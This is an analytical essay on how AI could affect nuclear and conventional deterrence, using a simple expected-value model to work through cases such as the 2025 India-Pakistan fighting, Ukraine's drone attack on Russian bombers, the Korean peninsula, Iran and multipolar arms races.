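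Safety from all-out war can free nuclear rivals to fight smaller wars, a problem known as the stability-instability paradox. If the attacker wants only an island worth 30 and p is 0.6, the attack is worth 18 before any punishment, and a nuclear threat deters it if q is at least 0.4 per cent. But a government that would retaliate for the destruction of its cities has little reason to risk them over an island. If the attacker puts q at 0.1 per cent, the attack is worth 16 and goes ahead.

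According to Johnson's *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (2024), the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart made this point about the hydrogen bomb in 1954, seven years before Snyder's essay. AI could strengthen the paradox. If it raises p to 0.9, the attack on the island is worth 27 before punishment, and the chance of nuclear retaliation needed to deter it more than doubles, to 0.85 per cent.

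Johnson contrasts two interpretations of the paradox. In the "red-line" model, nuclear stalemate limits how far violence can escalate, so leaders can fight below that limit fairly safely. In the "brinkmanship" model, every clash carries some risk of escalation that nobody fully controls, and states use that risk to extract concessions. Which model a leader believes affects whether a small attack seems worthwhile. If a clash has a 0.5 per cent chance of becoming a nuclear war by accident, that alone should deter an attack on the island at p = 0.6. A leader who believes the red-line model will attack anyway, and ten such clashes would carry about a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war.

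Johnson favours the brinkmanship model and doubts that better warning systems would make crises safer. He cites Jervis, who wrote that better brakes would not make the game of chicken safer because the drivers would go faster. Johnson's main evidence is a pair of fictional scenarios about Taiwan, which can show how a war might escalate but not how likely escalation is. He also points out that earlier research relies heavily on the American-Soviet and Indian-Pakistani rivalries.

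*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a fear that AI could speed up a conventional war so much that a country would lose before its leaders had time to think about nuclear weapons. To avoid this, leaders might let local commanders launch, or rely on launch on warning. The article also gives a reason for doubt, since nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat. The danger is greater where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because an attack on one could disable the other.

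### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan fit the first row, though with much less advanced AI. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India attacked targets across the border. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, describes the fighting that followed as the first large-scale aerial combat and missile and drone strikes between nuclear-armed states. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that Indian airstrikes reached deep inside Pakistan. The fighting stopped on 10 May.

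Both sides flew drones, but there is little public evidence that AI had much effect on the fighting. Its role in propaganda was clearer. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated on social media, along with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. The centre argues that such fakes can work without convincing anyone if they create enough doubt to make caution look weak. There is no public evidence that either government acted on them.

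The conflict supports the paradox, because nuclear weapons did not prevent the fighting but both governments kept it limited. It fits less well with the idea that a clear line separates small attacks from threats to survival. India hit an air base close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and Pakistan has long reserved the right to use those weapons first. India evidently thought the risk was acceptable, but the fact that neither side used nuclear weapons during the four days of fighting can't show whether it was right.

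### One nuclear power leads in AI

Goldstein and Salib argue that the outcome of an AGI race depends mostly on what happens to nuclear deterrence. They first consider a country that is the only one with AGI. It could set the equivalent of millions of brilliant scientists to work on hypersonic missiles or directed-energy weapons, fly millions of autonomous combat drones and overwhelm its enemies' cyber defences. It might also be tempted to attack before its rivals caught up, but they might still be able to destroy it with nuclear weapons.

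If nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the AGI race still cannot safely invade a nuclear rival, but it can expect to win more proxy wars, in which great powers fight through other countries or back opposing sides. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans did not care enough about Ukraine to risk a Russian nuclear strike. Similarly, if the United States lost the race, it could still protect its own territory but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The world might see many more wars without a much higher risk of all-out nuclear war.

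Proxy wars may be harder to win than this suggests. As Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, the United States had unquestioned technological superiority in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars. A nuclear rival can also arm the other side, as the United States has done in Ukraine. An AI leader would probably win more of these wars than it would without its lead, but it couldn't count on winning any particular one.

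If nuclear deterrence fails, Goldstein and Salib expect both countries to be in danger. An AGI that could disable a rival's arsenal would leave its owner as the only effective nuclear power, able to demand tribute or annex territory. They doubt that disabling an arsenal would be easy, for much the same reasons that a disarming strike is difficult. But a country that feared losing its arsenal this way might take desperate precautions, such as letting more people order a launch or building a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically unless someone enters a cryptographic code at regular intervals. If someone had to enter the code once a day and each attempt had a one in a million chance of failing, the risk of an accidental launch over 30 years would be about 1 per cent.

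In another proposed scenario, a weaker state hides a large stockpile of nuclear weapons in a remote place and threatens to set it off if the state faces destruction. Missile defences would be useless against this, and the explosions might cause a nuclear winter, a collapse of the climate that would hurt everyone. But in most studies, nuclear winter results from the smoke of burning cities, so explosions far from any city might not cause one. The threat would also be hard to believe unless the government making it expected to lose everything.

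Goldstein and Salib's two outcomes are better understood as the ends of a range. Let s be the leader's estimate of the chance that enough of the laggard's arsenal survives to retaliate. The expected punishment is then qsC. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.5, invading the laggard for a gain of 100 is worthwhile only if s is below 8 per cent. If the leader thinks victory would bring lasting world dominance, worth 1,000, invading is worthwhile whenever s is below 89 per cent. Valuing AI supremacy very highly can therefore weaken nuclear deterrence even when the leader thinks the laggard would probably still be able to retaliate.

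The leader might also wear the laggard down gradually. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls this "escalation management" and suggests that the leader could take away the laggard's power in small slices or use persuasion to manipulate its decisions. Suppose the laggard would lose 1,000 units of value in a nuclear war and 1,500 if it were totally subjugated. It would fight rather than be subjugated all at once. But if the leader proceeded in 15 steps, each taking 100 units, no single step would be worth a war. To prevent this, the laggard has to decide early which step it will not tolerate and convince the leader that it would fight over that step.

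### Why the laggard may act early

Pimpale describes three options for a nuclear state that lags in AI. It can build more weapons, though it may spend more on each new silo than the leader spends on countering it. It can try to close the AI gap, either peacefully or by disrupting the leader's supplies, poisoning its training data or sabotaging its training runs. Or it can seek a treaty that limits interceptors, satellites or the computing power used for military research, though the leader has little reason to sign one that helps only the other side. Sabotage also becomes much less useful once the leader has trained its most capable models. These constraints give the lagging state a reason to act early.

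How drastically the laggard should act depends on its alternatives. Suppose it sees a 20 per cent chance that the leader will eventually be able to dictate to it, which would be a loss of 1,000. This lowers S, the value of waiting, from 10 to −190. A nuclear attack on the leader would still be far worse than waiting if it carried a 50 per cent chance of retaliation that inflicted a loss of 2,000. Covert sabotage with an expected value of −100 would be better than waiting. A rational laggard is therefore more likely to choose sabotage or a larger arsenal than all-out war, but either could start a crisis that made war look harder to avoid.

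The country leading in AI may benefit from a smaller lead. In CFR's *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby suggests that somewhat more powerful Chinese AI might be stabilising, noting that the United States used atomic bombs when no other country had them. But Truman's government chose not to attack the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly, so the precedent is mixed. A smaller gap would reduce China's fear of being disarmed, but it might also make the two countries race harder.

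### A nuclear state against a stronger conventional army

A state that has nuclear weapons but a weaker army will be tempted to deter conventional attacks with nuclear threats. A large nuclear strike would be out of proportion to most such attacks, so smaller weapons can make the threat more believable. If a low-yield weapon cuts the punishment C from 2,000 to 400 but raises its probability q from 1 to 10 per cent, the expected punishment doubles from 20 to 40.

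This reasoning also applies to countries with strong armies. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the United States, China and Russia are all pursuing "more usable" tactical nuclear weapons for regional wars. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon alleges that China wants low-yield warheads partly to deter non-nuclear military action. The drawback is that countries are more likely to use such weapons.

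When only one side has nuclear weapons, the other can rely on denial, and AI may make its army strong enough to stop an invasion. It can also threaten conventional punishment. Attacking its opponent's nuclear forces is much more dangerous, though Ukraine attacked Russia's on 1 June 2025.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

Over 18 months, Ukraine's security service smuggled small drones into Russia, then launched 117 of them from trucks near bases that housed strategic bombers. Ukrainian sources said the attack hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least 13, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* American officials estimated about 20 aircraft hit and 10 destroyed. CEPA's *Ukraine Attack the Spider’s Web Still Needs Humans* cites open-source estimates of at least 22 destroyed or damaged.

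AI helped in Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web, but people's smuggling and careful planning probably mattered more. According to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025), Ukraine reportedly used old Russian aircraft in museums as training data so that the drones could aim for weak spots. Ordinary open-source autopilot software kept the drones on course when their pilots briefly lost the signal. Operators miles away controlled the drones remotely, according to American University's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider Web Upended Traditional Rules of War* (2025).

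The attack does not fit a simple reading of the table, in which the threat of nuclear punishment should at least protect the nuclear forces themselves. Russian doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks that would disrupt Russia's ability to retaliate, but Russia responded with heavier conventional attacks, which The Soufan Center (2025) called a direct response to the operation.

Ukraine took the risk partly because it was already at war. Suppose hitting the bombers was worth 30 and had a 90 per cent chance of success. In peacetime, with S at 10, a 0.85 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation would deter the attack. If Russia will keep bombing Ukrainian cities anyway, so that S is −40, deterring the attack takes a chance of about 3.4 per cent. Ukraine also had good reason to think the chance was low. Russia was using the bombers to fire conventional missiles, and its silos and submarines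 were untouched, so it could still retaliate against a nuclear attack.

The chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons might have been much higher if Ukraine had threatened something Russia valued more. In 2022, according to Bunn, American agencies estimated a 50 per cent chance that Putin would use them if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea.

Ukraine is also an imperfect example of this pairing, because its AI-enabled forces are not clearly stronger than Russia's. But the attack showed that a country without nuclear weapons can damage nuclear forces cheaply. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that if conventional weapons could paralyse or limit a nuclear second strike, they might give states a reason to strike first. Losing a few dozen bombers didn't put Russia in that position, but a similar attack might do that to a country with a small arsenal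 and no missile submarines.

### North Korea and South Korea

South Korea has openly adopted all three postures against North Korea. Its "Kill Chain" plan calls for destroying North Korean missiles if a launch appears imminent, its missile defences are meant for denial, and it threatens massive conventional punishment, including attacks on the North's leaders. AI's role is still modest. Its most obvious use is helping to sort satellite and drone images to find mobile launchers.

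Better tracking could make the Kill Chain more effective but also make the peninsula more dangerous. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) argues that hunting mobile missiles makes nuclear crises more dangerous and encourages arms races, because a state can respond to better tracking by building more nuclear weapons. North Korea shows no sign of slowing its missile development, according to Perry World House. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* names North Korea and Pakistan as vulnerable states that might find automation tempting. North Korea's law on automatic retaliation is consistent with this, although the law doesn't require AI.

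The history of the Korean peninsula suggests that the table overstates the effect of nuclear weapons. In 2010 a torpedo sank a South Korean warship and killed 46 sailors. Investigators blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. Later that year North Korea shelled a South Korean island. South Korea limited its response both times. But North Korea had also made deadly attacks in the 1960s and 1980s, long before it had the bomb, and its artillery within range of Seoul already made a large retaliation risky. The 2010 events may therefore only look like examples of the stability-instability paradox.

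Economic strength has not produced much leverage either. Winter-Levy estimates that the United States and South Korea together have a 1,000-fold economic advantage over North Korea, but they can rarely make it do things it strongly opposes. An AI lead might have the same limits.

### A state with both against a state with neither

The United States has nuclear weapons and advanced AI, and Iran has neither. The table therefore suggests that the United States can credibly threaten to strike first, as it did in 2025 and 2026. AI helped with targeting in 2026, but it is unclear how much it added to ordinary air power.

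The war shows that the stronger side may not get what it wants. In late 2026 Perry World House judged that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its programme had not so far succeeded. Iran used missiles and cheap drones to punish America's partners in the Gulf. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) blames the Biden administration for failing to modernise the American military for drones and AI after the war in Ukraine had shown the need.

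Part of the explanation is that the demand on Iran was compellence. A state will give up a weapons programme only if it expects to be safer afterwards. The June 2025 attack had come just before planned talks, so Iranian leaders had little reason to believe that negotiating would protect them. In the model, they placed a low value on complying, and more bombing did not raise it.

The experiences of Ukraine, Libya and North Korea may lead other states to conclude that they need nuclear weapons. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia later invaded it. Libya ended its nuclear programme in 2003, and NATO bombed it in 2011. North Korea kept its programme and has not been invaded. But these are selected cases. Most countries without nuclear weapons have not been invaded either, and North Korea had other ways to deter an invasion.

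Seeking a nuclear weapon is also dangerous until the weapon is finished. Suppose a state sees a 10 per cent chance of an invasion that would do it 500 units of harm, for an expected loss of 50. A finished weapon would remove that danger. But there is a 20 per cent chance that a preventive attack will stop the programme and do another 200 units of harm, and sanctions will do 30. The programme then has an expected benefit of 0.8 × 50 = 40 and an expected harm of 0.2 × 200 + 30 = 70, so it isn't worthwhile. If a rival's AI-enabled army doubles the chance of invasion, the expected benefit rises to 80 and the programme becomes worthwhile.

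AI could also change a small country's odds of completing a weapons programme. It might help with the engineering, but it might also help foreign intelligence services find the project. If detection improves faster than AI-assisted weapons design, a state that starts a programme for its own security could easily provoke the attack it fears.

### Neither side has nuclear weapons

Without nuclear weapons, differences in military strength matter more. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1983 that conventional deterrence usually fails when an attacker believes it can win quickly and with few losses. AI can encourage this belief if it seems able to disable the enemy's air defences or command systems on the first day of a war.

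Azerbaijan's 2020 victory over Armenia is a partial example. Turkish and Israeli drones helped it win in 44 days, but people controlled most of them and advanced AI played little part. Azerbaijan's advantage was mainly in equipment and planning.

Denial is usually the best choice here. Cutting the attacker's chance of success, p, from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the probability of conventional punishment needed for deterrence from 62.5 to 25 per cent, which a determined government might achieve. Cheap drones and open-weight models make denial affordable for small countries. The danger is that an attacker who can't see how good the defender's software is will overestimate its own chance of a quick victory and start a long war that neither side would have chosen.

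### Allies under another state's nuclear protection

Some countries without nuclear weapons have an ally that promises to use its own on their behalf, which strategists call extended deterrence. Such a promise is hard to make credible, a problem Schelling illustrated with California and France. NYU DRI's *From Reading Men to Predictive Machines* asks whether Washington would risk Los Angeles or San Francisco to defend Tokyo or Seoul.

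Denial can help a doubtful nuclear threat deter an attack on an ally. If the ally's AI-enabled drones and missile defences cut p from 0.6 to 0.3, the chance of nuclear retaliation needed to deter the attack falls from 2.5 to 1 per cent, so the protector's threat can work even if it is no more credible than before.

AI could also affect the promise to defend allies by improving damage limitation. According to Winter-Levy, supporters argue that a country able to destroy much of its enemy's arsenal would be more believable when it threatened to escalate for an ally. But while the ability to destroy most of China's weapons could reassure Japan, it would also frighten China into building more.

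Allies are already considering alternatives. *The New Nuclear Age* (Lissner and Dumbacher, 2026) cites a mutual defence pact between Saudi Arabia and Pakistan and closer security cooperation in Europe. According to Perry World House, French president Emmanuel Macron announced plans in March 2026 to enlarge France's arsenal and adopt "forward deterrence" to help protect other European states.

Japan and South Korea may not seek their own nuclear weapons, though NYU DRI reports that many people now expect them to sooner or later. Both have promised not to under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would risk sanctions, and could be attacked before they finished. A more immediate risk is that an ally drags its protector into a war. If South Korea used its Kill Chain because software wrongly detected an imminent launch, the United States would have to decide within minutes whether to join a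 war it hadn't started.

### More than two nuclear powers

Analysing two sides at a time also leaves out other countries. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), the Yale strategist Paul Bracken argues that the next 15 years will be intrinsically more dangerous because military technology is changing, nuclear weapons have returned to the centre of strategic competition, and power is spreading to more countries. Nuclear weapons now matter to second- and third-tier powers as well as superpowers.

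Bracken is particularly concerned about AI that tracks moving targets, such as missiles, submarines, aircraft carriers and groups of leaders. He compares it to a car insurer's phone app, which combines location and driving data to learn a customer's habits and tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. Armed forces can similarly combine satellite images, data from hacked phones and drone video. He doesn't expect any country to keep such an advantage for long, because others will copy it or find something better.

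When several countries have nuclear weapons, a system built to track one rival's weapons can also threaten the others. According to Laird's *The Second Nuclear Age Arrives* (2025), Bracken has written that China's most important targets are "other people's nuclear weapons", and lists those of the United States, India, Russia, North Korea and Pakistan. If China learned to find American launchers or submarines, India might fear for its own and build more weapons, and Pakistan might then respond to India. This could happen even if these countries had no dispute with each other about AI.

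Sizing an arsenal is also harder against two rivals than against one. To have 200 warheads left after an attack that destroys 80 per cent of its arsenal, a country needs 1,000. If it wants 200 left for each of two rivals, it needs 2,000, and each rival will see an arsenal twice as large as the one needed to deter it alone. Three countries can't each match the other two combined. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, so nothing legally prevents such a build-up.

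A third power could also intervene in a war between two others, or profit from it. Bunn leaves open whether other nuclear states would join in or stay out. An attacker that expects a third country to help the defender has more to lose, which strengthens deterrence. But it may also attack sooner, before that country is ready. With AI agents, a third party could also hack one rival and make the other look responsible.

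The political scientist Mark Bell doubts that all this amounts to a new age. He argues in CISAC's *How New is the New Nuclear Age?* (2026) that many of its supposed features have precedents and don't require new theories, though the world may be just as dangerous. For example, the Soviet-Chinese border fighting of 1969 involved two nuclear powers and worried a third. Bell is probably right about the theory, since the inequality still applies to each decision. But its terms are harder to estimate when one country's move changes the calculations of several others.

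### Whether resolve matters more than weapons

Critics of tables like this one argue that the side that cares more tends to win, whatever weapons or AI each side has. Winter-Levy says that among nuclear states the "balance of nerves" matters more than the balance of power. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Russia can still resist American pressure on issues it cares about enough to risk nuclear escalation. On this view, a better AI model would do little to change the outcome.

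The inequality largely supports this objection where nuclear weapons are involved. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 30 to the value of an attack. With nuclear punishment at 2,000, a rise of only 1.5 percentage points in q cancels that gain, and a government that clearly cares a great deal about what is at stake could easily raise q by that much. With conventional punishment at 80, q would have to rise by 37.5 points. Resolve can therefore outweigh a large AI advantage between nuclear powers, but much less easily between states without nuclear weapons.

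Resolve is also an imperfect explanation, because it is hard to measure before a crisis, and afterwards people are tempted to assume that the winner must have cared more. A state's stakes largely determine whether others believe its threats, but its weapons determine which threats it can make. Ukraine has far more at stake in its war than Russia does, but it could not threaten Russia with nuclear retaliation. Iran's determination may have kept it from giving in, but it did not prevent the bombing.

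For the United States, this matters most with Taiwan. If China cares more about the island than Americans do, an American threat of nuclear punishment will be hard to believe, and better AI won't make Americans care more. Denial is the better choice because it depends much less on resolve.
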